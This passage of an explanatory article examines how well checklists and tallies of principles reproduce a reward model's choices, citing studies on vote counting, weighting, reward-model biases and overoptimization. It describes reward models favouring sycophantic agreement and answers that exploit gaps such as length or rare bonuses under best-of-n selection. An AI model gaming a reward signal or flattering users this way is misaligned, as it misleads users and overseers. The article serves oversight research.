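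In other ways the comparison is unfair to the tally. According to the published instructions, the judge received the user's prompt, but the voting model received only the two answers. It had to guess about exceptions that depend on the prompt, such as a request for brevity. This missing information, rather than the counting, may explain some of the disagreement.

The way the researchers chose the principles also made majority vote less accurate on new pairs. With the original principles, majority vote got 69.5% of the training labels right but only 60.7% of the new ones. The judge's accuracy fell much less, from 66.4% to 64.5%. The researchers had picked the list that made majority vote most accurate on the training pairs, which fitted some of the noise in those pairs. In a separate comparison, Clifford and colleagues ranked each principle by its own record of right and wrong votes, and the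 judge's lead over majority vote on new pairs shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4. But this simpler selection tended to fill the list with near-duplicates.

Adding principles beyond the first 20 or 30 barely improved accuracy, and on Chatbot Arena it reduced accuracy, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

### Why a small tree looks like a priority rule

The single decision tree did worst, even though a tree can in principle represent any way of combining votes. Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A tree checks one item at a time until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that specifies the winner, so it needs an enormous number of leaves to count votes.

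A decision tree that exactly reproduces the majority vote of 29 items, each voting for A or B, needs at least 16,384 leaves for A alone. A leaf can pick A only after at least 15 votes for A, because with only 14 the remaining votes could all go to B. At most 14 items are unasked at that point, so each leaf that picks A covers at most 2¹⁴ voting patterns. A wins in 2²⁸ patterns, which requires at least 2²⁸ / 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves. In general, a tree that exactly reproduces the majority vote of d items, with d odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves.

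A priority rule with d items needs only 2d + 1 leaves, or 59 for 29 items. Each item adds one leaf for A and one for B, and a final leaf covers pairs where no item applies.

A tree small enough to read is therefore likely to resemble a priority rule, whatever process produced the choices. With refined principles, the fitted trees agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of pairs and with majority vote on 83.7%. Such a tree fitted to a reward model would look like an ordered list of priorities even if the model weighted 29 different qualities equally.

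Boosted trees can approximate a count because they add up the outputs of many trees. They did about as well as majority vote but did not clearly beat it. If there is a much better way to combine the votes than counting them, this flexible method did not find it. The judge's remaining advantage could come from the prompt, its own preferences or criteria missing from the list.

### One principle, different votes

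Clifford and colleagues also had all six language models apply the same sample of principles to the same pairs. For the original principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both labeled it as applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of this disagreement comes from individual models being inconsistent. When asked again about the same principle and pair, a model repeated its vote 80.5% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. Agreement between different models was lower, at 72.2%, because they read the text differently. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed most often, on 79.9% of votes, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agreed on 65.4%.

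Refinement hardly changed agreement on votes, which rose to 73.0%, an increase well within the margin of error. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%, because rewriting had added conditions and exceptions on which the models could disagree.

Disagreements over single votes can partly cancel out in a count of 15 votes if the models do not all lean the same way. Clifford and colleagues do not report how often two models' complete counts give the same winner, so the effect of these disagreements on a whole summary is unknown.

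The choice of model also affects what goes on the list. On PRISM, a judge correctly predicted 65.7% of the labels using a list from DeepSeek v3.1 and 66.0% using one from GPT-4o-mini. The DeepSeek list favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character's traits. The GPT-4o-mini list favoured answers that invite further discussion or give practical cash-flow advice. Like Waller's fungible weights, the two lists fit about equally well even though their items are mostly different.

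### Equal weights against learned weights

Clifford and colleagues did not try a plain weighted sum of the votes. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with learned ones for writing tasks in online retail, such as product descriptions and replies to customers. Its checklist has 37 abilities, and each of the 69 tasks uses the ones that apply to it. Three language models score an answer from 0 to 10 on most of these abilities, and simple programs check the rest, such as whether the output has the required format. The aim was to match the choices of people who work in retail, using only pairs on which they were unanimous.

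The learned weights cannot be negative, so learning never reverses an item's direction. Any gain over equal weights comes from the sizes of the weights alone.

| Weights | New queries from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| One learned set for all tasks | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| One learned set per category of task | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| One learned set per task | 89.0% | |

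A single set of learned weights improved agreement by 2 to 3 percentage points, a modest gain, as one would expect from the flat maximum. Learning separate weights for each task improved agreement by 6.4 points on familiar tasks and removed more than a third of the errors made with equal weights. The figures for category and task weights may be slightly inflated, because Liang and colleagues used the same held-out pairs to decide how closely those weights should follow the more general ones.

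The per-task gain makes sense because the learned priorities varied so much between tasks. Content mattered most for product descriptions, style for user reviews, and format for food delivery recommendations, which appear in fixed layouts. Equal weights may fit each of these tasks acceptably, but they cannot represent this variation. A reward model for a general assistant has to score a much wider range of tasks.

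Agreement of 82.5% is much higher than the 60.7 to 64.6% that a count achieved on general conversations, but most of the difference probably comes from the data. Unanimous pairs are easier to predict than ordinary ones, and the retail tasks have clearer requirements. The equal-weight rule also averages scores from 0 to 10 instead of simply tallying.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used a language model's ratings as its target, rather than human labels or a reward model's scores. The language model rated answers while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. Ten other judges scored each answer on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. The plain average of the ten scores explained 49.8% of the variance in the ratings. A regression on that average, which the paper describes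 as only adjusting its scale, explained 54.4%, and a small neural network given all ten scores explained 57.8%.

More than half of the network's advantage over the plain average therefore came from matching the scale of the ratings. Matching the scale helps reproduce scores but doesn't change which of two answers has the higher total. Much of the remaining variance came from the target itself. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged the ratings of all 14 characters instead of using one at random, the share of variance explained by a learned formula rose from 57.5% to 69.5%.

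### Five human ratings and six reward models

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) is mainly about how developers use reward scores to select training data, but one supporting analysis tests how closely a short list of ratings can reproduce those scores. It measures how much the five human ratings in HelpSteer2, from helpfulness to verbosity, account for the variation in scores from six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

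Among answers to the same prompt, the five ratings accounted for 31 to 42% of the variance in scores, depending on the reward model, leaving a residual of 58 to 69%. Because the weights were fitted, this tests a weighted sum rather than a tally. Including helpfulness also gave the list an advantage, because helpfulness is close to an overall verdict on an answer. A useful summary would have to explain what makes the model treat an answer as helpful.

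Little of the residual is noise in the scores. When the researchers reworded the users' prompts, the scores barely changed, with a reliability of .95 or higher for every model they checked. The human ratings are noisier, with a reliability of about .71 for the averaged helpfulness ratings. If the other four ratings were equally reliable, perfect ratings would raise the explained share to very roughly 44 to 59%, which still leaves a great deal that these five qualities, added together, do not capture.

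More flexible methods did not do better from the answer text alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained four kinds of model on embeddings of the answers and simple features of the text. On new prompts, these models explained 7 to 35% of the total variance in scores. Their inputs did not include the prompt, so their predictions could not account for whether an answer addressed the question.

Average scores also differ between prompts. On HelpSteer2, 34 to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lay between prompts. The five ratings accounted for only 6 to 33% of this between-prompt variance, partly because people's average helpfulness ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt. In the older HelpSteer data, however, the ratings accounted for similar shares of the variance within prompts (23 to 46%) and between them (20 to 46%).

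A summary of how a reward model chooses between answers to one prompt can leave out the prompt's average score, but that average matters if a developer pools answers to many prompts and trains on the highest-scoring 30%. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average before making this selection on HelpSteer, the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages therefore contained useful information about quality, which a checklist built only from comparisons within prompts would leave out.

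### Essay scorers

Automated essay scoring is a similar but narrower problem. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained six neural networks to score school essays. For each of three essay prompts, one network scored expression and another scored conventions such as grammar. Like a reward model, each network turns a text into a single number that imitates human judgments, but it learned from scores instead of preference pairs and handled only one prompt.

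The researchers measured 61 features of every essay, such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation errors. They then tried to reproduce each network's scores from these features, ignoring the human scores at this stage.

| Summary of the 61 features | Share of variance in the network's scores explained |
|---|---|
| Six averages, grouped by theory | 33–57% |
| Averages of clusters of correlated features | 26–55% |
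| Up to eight statistical factors | 43–86% |
| Random forest using every feature | 81–95% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was tested on new essays. The other three methods, which fitted weights to their averages or factors, were tested on the same essays used to fit them, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

This shows that readable features can carry most of the information in an opaque network's scores, at least when every text answers the same question. The forest was more flexible than the averages and also had ten times as many inputs, and Hemenway and Wolfe did not fit a weighted sum to all 61 features. The study therefore can't establish that adding up features failed or that the forest succeeded by capturing interactions.

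The averages may also have lost information because of how the method combined features. It grouped features that were strongly correlated, whether positively or negatively, and averaged each group. The published description doesn't mention reversing the negatively correlated features first. If the method didn't do this, a feature that rises with quality and one that falls with it would largely cancel out. The averages would then lack the correct directions that Dawes's equal-weight formulas depended on.

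The study also gives a reason not to copy a checklist from the official scoring guide. Hemenway and Wolfe took the forest's 15 most important features and measured how much of their total importance came from features that matched the guide. The share was 90 to 95% for expression but only 12 to 18% for conventions. One researcher decided which features matched. The grammar measures were also crude, so the networks may have been responding to real errors that the features missed. Even so, a checklist built from the guide and these measures would have left out most of what best predicted the conventions scores.

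### A count against a reward model's own choices

None of these studies counts checklist items and compares the total with a reward model's own choices. Clifford and colleagues counted votes, but compared the counts with human labels and with a judge that had read the same list. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models' scores, but fitted weights to the ratings.

Their figures suggest that a weighted sum of the five ratings, which explains 31 to 42% of the variance, would pick the same winner as the reward model on roughly 69 to 72% of pairs. This estimate uses the earlier formula, which assumes that both totals are normally distributed. Under the same assumptions, a tally of the five ratings would do worse, though a better list could match the reward model considerably more often.

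A direct test would take fairly little work. A reward model would score many pairs of answers, and a judge who can see the prompt would decide which answer each item favours. A researcher would use the reward model's choices on half of the pairs to decide whether each item counts for or against an answer, then measure on the other half how often the tally picks the model's winner. They would report ties and pairs with conflicting items separately.

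Fitting a weighted sum to the same verdicts would show where the tally's errors come from. If the weighted sum matched the model on 90% of pairs and the tally matched it on 75%, the list would contain the right items, and a few weights would correct most of the errors. If both matched it on only 72%, new weights would not help, and the researcher would need to look for missing items or items whose effects depend on one another.

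## Thresholds, interactions and items missing from the list

A tally gives an item one point regardless of the prompt, the rest of the answer, or how much the two answers differ on that item. With a reward model, one serious fault can earn an answer a low score despite its other merits, a second source can add nothing to the first, and a refusal can raise the score for one request and lower it for another. Each of these effects makes a tally less faithful, even if every item on the list matters to the model, and each requires a different change to the tally.

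| What the reward model does | Do better weights repair it? | Do interaction terms? | Do separate lists by type of prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: one fault outweighs everything else | Yes, if the fault is on the list | Not needed | Not needed |
| Threshold: more of a quality stops mattering at some level | No, but redefining the item does | No | No |
| Diminishing returns: each extra amount adds less | Only after splitting the item into steps | No | No |
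| One item counts only alongside another | Partly | Yes | No |
| An item's direction depends on the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |

An interaction term is an extra entry for two things occurring together, such as "is correct and cites a source", with its own weight. A tally often works well without one. For example, the earlier model gives 3 points for a correct answer and 2 more for a source, but only if the answer is correct. Separate weights of 3 and 2 pick the same winner as the model whenever it scores two answers differently. The only error is that they rank a wrong answer with a source above a wrong answer without one, while the model scores the two equally.

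### A fault in one answer out of a hundred

Suppose a reward model ranks answers by counting ordinary qualities, but an answer with one serious fault, such as instructions that could injure someone, always loses to an answer without it. The fault occurs in 1% of answers, independently of everything on the checklist. The checklist omits the fault but otherwise matches the model perfectly.

The chance that exactly one answer in a random pair has the fault is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. The model always picks the other answer in these pairs, while the tally picks it half the time. They therefore disagree on 0.99% of pairs and agree on just over 99%. (In one pair out of 10,000 both answers have the fault, and we can assume that the ordinary qualities decide.)

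On the pairs that the fault decides, the tally is right only about half the time, which the 99% figure doesn't show. Once a fault outweighs everything else, the figure also doesn't depend on how serious the fault is, because penalties of 20 and 2,000 points produce the same winners. Only the fault's frequency matters. A fault in a share f of answers lowers agreement by f × (1 − f), so one that occurs in 10% of answers lowers it by 9 percentage points.

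In a test on 1,000 random pairs, the fault would decide about 20 pairs, and there would be about 10 disagreements. Clifford and colleagues' comparison of vote counts with human labels had margins of error of 2 to 3 points, so it would not have detected a gap of this size.

Assuming independence may overstate how often the tally agrees with the reward model, because dangerous instructions could also be the most detailed and best organized answers in the sample. Even if the tally picked the faulty answer every time, agreement would still be 98%.

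Listing the fault as one more item helps only modestly. If there are ten other items, each equally likely to favour either answer, adding the fault as an eleventh raises the tally's agreement on the pairs it decides from 50% to about 62%, because the answer without the fault still loses whenever it trails by two or more on the other ten. Giving the fault a weight of 11 would settle every such pair correctly, as would an instruction above the list to reject any answer with the fault before counting. A veto is therefore easy to express in a summary once someone knows about it.

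### Thresholds and diminishing returns

People often stop caring about a quality once there is enough of it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Ten used thresholds or some other non-linear treatment of a patient's features. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that dialysis patients live 5 to 10 years on average.

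A tally with the item "has more dependents" would give a point to a patient with two dependents over a patient with one, but these participants would not. Changing the weight doesn't help, since any weight that makes one dependent count for more than none also makes two count for more than one. Changing the item to "has at least one dependent" solves the problem. For a reward model, the equivalent change would be from "cites more sources" to "cites at least one source".

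A tally can represent diminishing returns as a series of thresholds. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines how travellers' ratings of six aspects of a hotel relate to their overall rating on Tripadvisor. With the other aspects held at three stars, raising service from one star to two increased the overall rating more than the same improvement in location or value did. Raising any of the three from four stars to five had almost no effect. A summary could replace "has better service" with "service has at least two stars", "at least three stars" and so on, each with its own weight, which would make it longer but keep it a sum.

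The problem is somewhat less severe for reward models than the kidney interviews suggest. Several participants ignored a difference between two patients because it was small, and one gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Those rules require comparing the two patients. An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, so what a feature adds to one answer's score can't depend on the other answer. The 20 participants were also describing their own reasoning, which may differ from how they decided. Four of them described a simpler method for hard choices, which was to give each patient points.

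Even when thresholds are real, they can have little effect on accuracy. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted models to the kidney choices of 15 people in one study and 40 in another. Their method can represent thresholds, because it learns a separate curve for each feature, and can let one feature change how the others count. It predicted 90% of new choices in both studies. A plain weighted sum, fitted by logistic regression, predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second.

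The gap was larger for simulated judges that followed thresholds and similar rules by design, at 89% against 85%. One of these judges was a tally that gave a patient one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having any dependents and having waited more than six years. Random noise then altered the difference in points. The learned curves recovered the jumps at one dependent and at six years, while the weighted sum showed straight lines. Yet their accuracies were close, at 76% and 74%, so comparing accuracy alone would have given little reason to look for a threshold.

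### Items that change direction

A refusal is usually a good answer to a request for help with a crime and a bad answer to a request for a recipe. Suppose a reward model always scores refusals this way, and that the other items on the list balance out. If half of the pairs with a refusal come from dangerous requests and half from harmless ones, a tally gets half of them wrong whether it counts a refusal for or against a response. A fitted weight would be close to zero, which would suggest that refusals don't affect the model's scores, even though they decide every one of these pairs.

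Now suppose 90% of those pairs come from harmless requests. The tally will count refusal against an answer and be right on 90% of the pairs. All of its errors will be on the dangerous requests, where it will always predict that the model prefers compliance.

Adding "the request is dangerous" to the list would have no effect, because both answers reply to the same prompt and the item can never favour one over the other. It matters only when combined with a property of the answer, as in "refuses a dangerous request" and "refuses a harmless request", each with its own direction. Two separate lists, one for each type of request, would achieve the same thing.

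Cousins and colleagues give this approach some theoretical support. They consider judges for whom some features (the conditions) determine how the others count, and the effects of those other features combine independently. With a few further assumptions about consistency, they prove that a decision tree can always represent such a judge if it checks the conditions and has an additive rule at the end of each branch. One participant fitted this pattern, since extra years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The model with that condition predicted 78% of this person's choices, and a weighted sum predicted 76%.

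However, the number of lists can double with each yes-or-no condition. Three conditions need up to eight lists and ten need up to 1,024, which is too many for a person to read. Someone also has to sort the prompts, and a question about medicine doses could go on either list.

Rewording the item as "refuses only when it should" leaves the difficult judgment to whoever grades it, and graders often disagree about what an item means. The tally could then count the item in one direction for every prompt, but it would no longer show where the reward model draws the line between requests to refuse and requests to answer, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

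### How badly adding can go wrong

Items that change direction are an obvious problem for a count. Kitch and Shah ask what else can go wrong when there are no such items. They assume a judge's preferences are monotone, meaning that improving an option on one criterion never lowers its overall score.

A judge who never penalizes an improvement may still have preferences that are not additive. Let (3, 1) stand for an option that scores 3 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, and suppose a judge prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2) and (3, 2) to (2, 3). An additive rule that agrees with both choices must prefer (3, 1) to (1, 3), whatever value it assigns to each score on each criterion. This follows from adding the two inequalities, because the value of a 2 on each criterion appears on both sides and cancels. But a judge can make the first two choices and prefer (1, 3) to (3, 1) without ever penalizing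 an improvement, so no choice of weights can describe that judge's preferences.

Kitch and Shah prove a general result about this kind of conflict. For some monotone preferences, every additive model has an error above a fixed minimum, even if it can reshape each criterion, reshape the total and include products of the criteria as interaction terms. A companion proof shows that, for some monotone preferences, any additive model without products puts at least a fixed share of pairs in the wrong order.

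They describe the first result as error "as bad as randomly guessing outputs up to a constant factor", but the constant factor matters a great deal. In the proof it is 1/18,432, measured as average squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.007. Guessing 0.5 every time could give an average squared error of up to 0.25. The proof therefore shows that the worst-case error can't be driven to zero, however many criteria there are and however finely they are graded, but not that it is close to the error from guessing. The true worst case may be larger than the guaranteed minimum.

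Kitch and Shah prove that uneven samples can make one of two equally important criteria look more important, and can reverse the order of two unequal ones. For example, a reward model might give a point only to answers that are both correct and sourced, so that the two items matter equally. If we fit a weighted sum, without a constant term, to a sample in which correct answers without a source are three times as common as wrong answers with one, correctness gets a third of the weight that sourcing gets. This is because the correct but unsourced answers all score zero, which pulls down the weight on correctness.

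To test how much this matters in practice, Kitch and Shah used Tripadvisor reviews to compare a weighted sum with a method that can learn any monotone function but leans towards a weighted sum when the data support one. They split the error on new reviews into an irreducible part, which remains under the best possible monotone function of the six ratings, and a reducible part, which is the rest.

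| Reviews | Prediction error, weighted sum | Prediction error, flexible method | Reducible error, weighted sum | Reducible error, flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | .245 | .217 | .041 | .013 |
| Business trips | .209 | .192 | .031 | .014 |
| Couples | .176 | .161 | .026 | .012 |
| Families | .219 | .200 | .030 | .011 |

The flexible method removed 54 to 69% of the reducible error but only 8 to 12% of the total. For all 2019 reviews, the typical error fell from about 0.49 stars to 0.47. The weighted sum noticeably misrepresented what travellers value, but most of its prediction error came from factors that no function of the six ratings could capture, such as differences in taste. Kitch and Shah conclude that a weighted sum may be good enough for predicting ratings, and that the flexible method is worth using when the aim is to learn what people care about, which is closer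 to the aim of summarizing a reward model.

A reward model is also a single judge rather than hundreds of thousands of travellers, so there may be less noise to mask the distortion. Kitch and Shah examined peer reviews that people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote of the same conference papers. Each review rated a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and gave an overall score. The irreducible error was 1.25 for people and 1.14 for Llama, but only 0.32 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore mapped the three ratings to the overall score much more consistently. Neither model was acting as a reward model, and the large gap between them suggests that consistency has to be measured for each model.

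Kitch and Shah also tested the additive assumption on 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They tried settings from fully flexible to fully linear, and the fully linear model had the highest error on reviews not used to fit it. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the other criteria had low marks, and about 1.2 when they had high marks.

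This is strong evidence that a weighted sum doesn't describe the ratings, but weaker evidence that it would rank a pair of papers in the wrong order. If every rating were the square of a plain sum, an extra point would also raise the rating of a strong paper more than that of a weak one, but the sum would still rank all the papers correctly.

### Items nobody listed

All these repairs assume that the relevant item is on the list. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including some of the best available, for influences on reward scores that a developer would not want.

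One study tested the effect of length with school mathematics problems. For each problem, it compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a wordy version of about 477. If length didn't matter, a reward model would prefer each correct version to the incorrect one equally often. All five models showed a difference, but not in the same direction. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalized longer answers, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The checklist item "is long: raises the score" would therefore be correct for the older model but wrong for these newer ones.

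The reward models also penalized hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge. In multiple-choice questions, results depended on the position of the correct option, with deviations of 2 to 28%.

One test of sycophancy used questions that each of five reward models had got right, but with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. A checklist with "is correct" but not "agrees with the user" would predict none of these errors. Adding the second item would give each answer one point, and the tie would have to be broken by guessing. For the least sycophantic model, the best fixed weights would always favor the correct answer and match the model's choice 76%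 of the time. Predicting more of its choices would require knowing which questions lead it to prefer the user's answer.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores correlate with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. They measured resemblance by how predictable the text was to one language model compared with nine others. The correlations were weak, averaging about .1, but reached .2 to .4 for some language models. By their rough calculation, resemblance accounts for about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average and 4 to 16% in the stronger cases.

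Small but constant influences like this can lower a summary's agreement more than a rare veto does. Under the normal-distribution formula used earlier for weighted sums, leaving out an independent influence that accounts for 1% of the variance lowers agreement by about 3 points, and leaving out one that accounts for 16% lowers it by about 13. The veto lowered agreement by 1 point, even though it decides every pair where it applies.

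Some of these biases were easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal numbers over answers with a certain property, such as wordiness, and over matched answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and removing it from the internal numbers weakens the bias. This worked for length and hedging, and for answer order in three of the five models. With all the corrections combined, the average score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues argue that the preference for particular models' styles is also too entangled with content for a single correction.

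In that study, "linear" refers to directions in the network's internal numbers, not to entries on a checklist. A bias that is hard to correct using those directions can still be easy to write as a checklist item. Sycophancy, for example, resisted the correction, but "agrees with the user" is a readable item. Resemblance to a particular model's prose is hard to correct and also hard to put on a checklist, since a human grader could not reliably mark it.

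### Why designers leave them out

A checklist written from the designers' intentions will tend to lack all of these items, because people list the qualities they hope to reward. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) base a training method on the assumption that the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, are few enough for a language model to name. They also assume that the spurious attributes, which merely accompany good answers in the training data, are far more numerous and mostly unknown. They did not measure this, but the variety of known biases makes it plausible.

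Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, studied five such features: length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. In one of their examples, a reward model called FsfairX compares a short, correct explanation of why leaves change colour in autumn with a long, well-formatted one that attributes the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". The model scored the false explanation higher, but only by about 0.016, which is a 50.4% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula.

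The effect was much larger across a whole benchmark. On RM-Bench, FsfairX picked the correct answer 88% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, and 50% of the time when the incorrect answer did. A checklist of intended qualities that always picked the correct answer would therefore match FsfairX on 88% of the first group and 50% of the second. It would be a worse summary of FsfairX than a checklist that made the same mistakes.

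Developers may also remove an item from the list because they think they have dealt with it. A team that had balanced its data to stop a reward model from favouring long answers would have good reason to leave length out. But in several of the models Fein and colleagues tested, such efforts had introduced a preference for short answers.

### The case for counting anyway

If each item always counts in the same direction, an additive summary can clearly contradict the judge only when the items conflict. When one answer is at least as good as the other on every item and better on some, a tally picks it, as does any weighted sum with positive weights. The judge will not choose the other answer. Thresholds and diminishing returns may produce a tie, and interactions may change the size of the preference, but none of these can reverse it. This helps explain why plain weighted sums did so well on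 the kidney choices and lost only a little accuracy on the hotels. The guarantee fails if an item changes direction or an important one is missing, because the tally can then be wrong even when all its items favor the same answer.

The simplicity of a count also makes some omissions easy to spot. A reviewer can see that none of the five items in the Saturn example concerns safety, but would find the same gap much harder to notice in a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features or in a random forest. A flexible summary can also hide a missing item. If length is not on the list, a method with many weights and interaction terms may reproduce much of its effect through items that go with length, such as "gives examples" and "covers several points". Agreement with the reward model then rises, even though no item mentions length. A tally is less able to compensate in this way, so more of the missing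 item's effect shows up as disagreement.

This advantage depends on the reader thinking of what is missing. Most reviewers would ask why a checklist doesn't mention dangerous advice, and after the GPT-4o episode many would ask about flattery. Few would think to ask about exclamation marks or the order of multiple-choice options, so researchers have begun to automate the search for such patterns. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a brief trial of this on preference data.

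## What a summary misses when a model is trained on the score

Most of the agreement rates so far come from ordinary answers, which researchers collected without regard to their scores. Training on the reward model's score makes high-scoring answers more common. An answer can score highly because it does well on the checklist, or because it has something that raises the reward model's score but isn't on the checklist. Selecting for high scores selects for both, so the part of the score that the checklist misses no longer averages out as it does on ordinary answers.

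### The best of 100 answers

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the reward score and the tally are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of .9. By the earlier formula, they rank 86% of random pairs the same way.

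The highest of 100 independent reward scores averages 2.51. An answer with a reward score of r has an expected tally of 0.9r, so the winner's tally averages 2.26. The residual is the reward score minus 0.9 times the tally. For the winner, it averages r − 0.81r = 0.19r, or 0.48. Residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44, so the winner's residual averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean.

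| Answers to choose from | Winner's reward score | Winner's tally | Winner's standardized residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.68 |

This problem is fairly mild. The residual accounts for 19% of the winner's lead over an average answer, however many answers there are, and the tally keeps rising with the reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) derive the general rule that, for normally distributed scores, selecting on one quantity raises a second by the correlation between them times the most the second could have risen.

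The tally does much worse at telling high-scoring answers apart. Among the top 1% of answers by reward score, its correlation with the score falls from .90 to .54, and the two rank only about two-thirds of pairs the same way. The reward scores in this group are close together, so the residual more often determines which answer scores higher. Late in training, when most answers already score well, these comparisons determine how the language model changes.

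Selection also makes some omissions from the checklist matter less. In the earlier veto example, an answer with the unlisted fault would almost never score highest out of 100. Omitting a feature the reward model rewards is more dangerous than omitting one it penalizes, because selection favors answers with the rewarded feature.

### When the residual has a heavy tail

The normal distribution makes very large residuals extremely rare. Suppose instead that the reward is the tally plus a 10-point bonus that one answer in 1,000 receives for something not on the list, such as a particular phrase. On ordinary answers, this tally looks better than the previous one, correlating .95 with the reward and agreeing with it on 99.9% of random pairs.

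The checklist describes the winning answers less well as selection increases. About 10% of batches of 100 answers contain a bonus answer, compared with 63% of batches of 1,000, and the bonus answer wins whatever its tally. Going from 100 answers to 1,000 therefore raises the winner's average reward from 3.2 to 7.7 but lowers its average tally from 2.27 to 1.37.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In the paper, the reward is true usefulness plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of usefulness, then average usefulness among answers above a very high score falls back to its level among ordinary answers, because very high totals almost always come from an enormous error alone. The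 result holds for any two independent parts, so it applies equally to a tally and its residual.

Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point may not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, a language model could earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful. It would only have to give the extreme answers slightly more often. If errors are light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, usefulness keeps growing as the penalty is relaxed.

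The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for text with very high scores and found only modest gains, on text that Llama would almost never write. But they examined just two reward models, and they measured the tails of the whole score, not the residual of a summary. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward.

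### Optimizing an imperfect reward model

Most research on selection is about the gap between a reward model and what people want, but the same arithmetic applies to the gap between a summary and the reward model it summarizes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then selected or trained for high proxy scores and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

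gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at d = α / β. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then made accurate predictions for up to 60,000.

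Normal, independent errors could not have produced the fall, because under those assumptions the gold score gains a fixed share of whatever the proxy gains, as the tally does in the table above. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to features that indicate quality only within the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better up to some length, but a proxy that has learned "longer is better" will keep rewarding length beyond it. A tally fitted to ordinary answers can fail as a summary in the same way if an item's effect reverses outside the range where someone checked it.

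Later work shows how little protection a low average error gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error as its average squared difference from the true reward, over the answers a language model ordinarily gives. They prove that for any method of choosing answers, there are cases where the result falls short of a target by at least

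¼ × √(C × average squared error)

C measures how concentrated the target's answers are on ones the language model rarely gives. If the target is to always answer as well as the best 1% of ordinary answers, C is 100. A typical error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then cause a loss of at least 0.10. This is a worst case, but it shows why a good average on ordinary answers can't rule out a bad result after selection.

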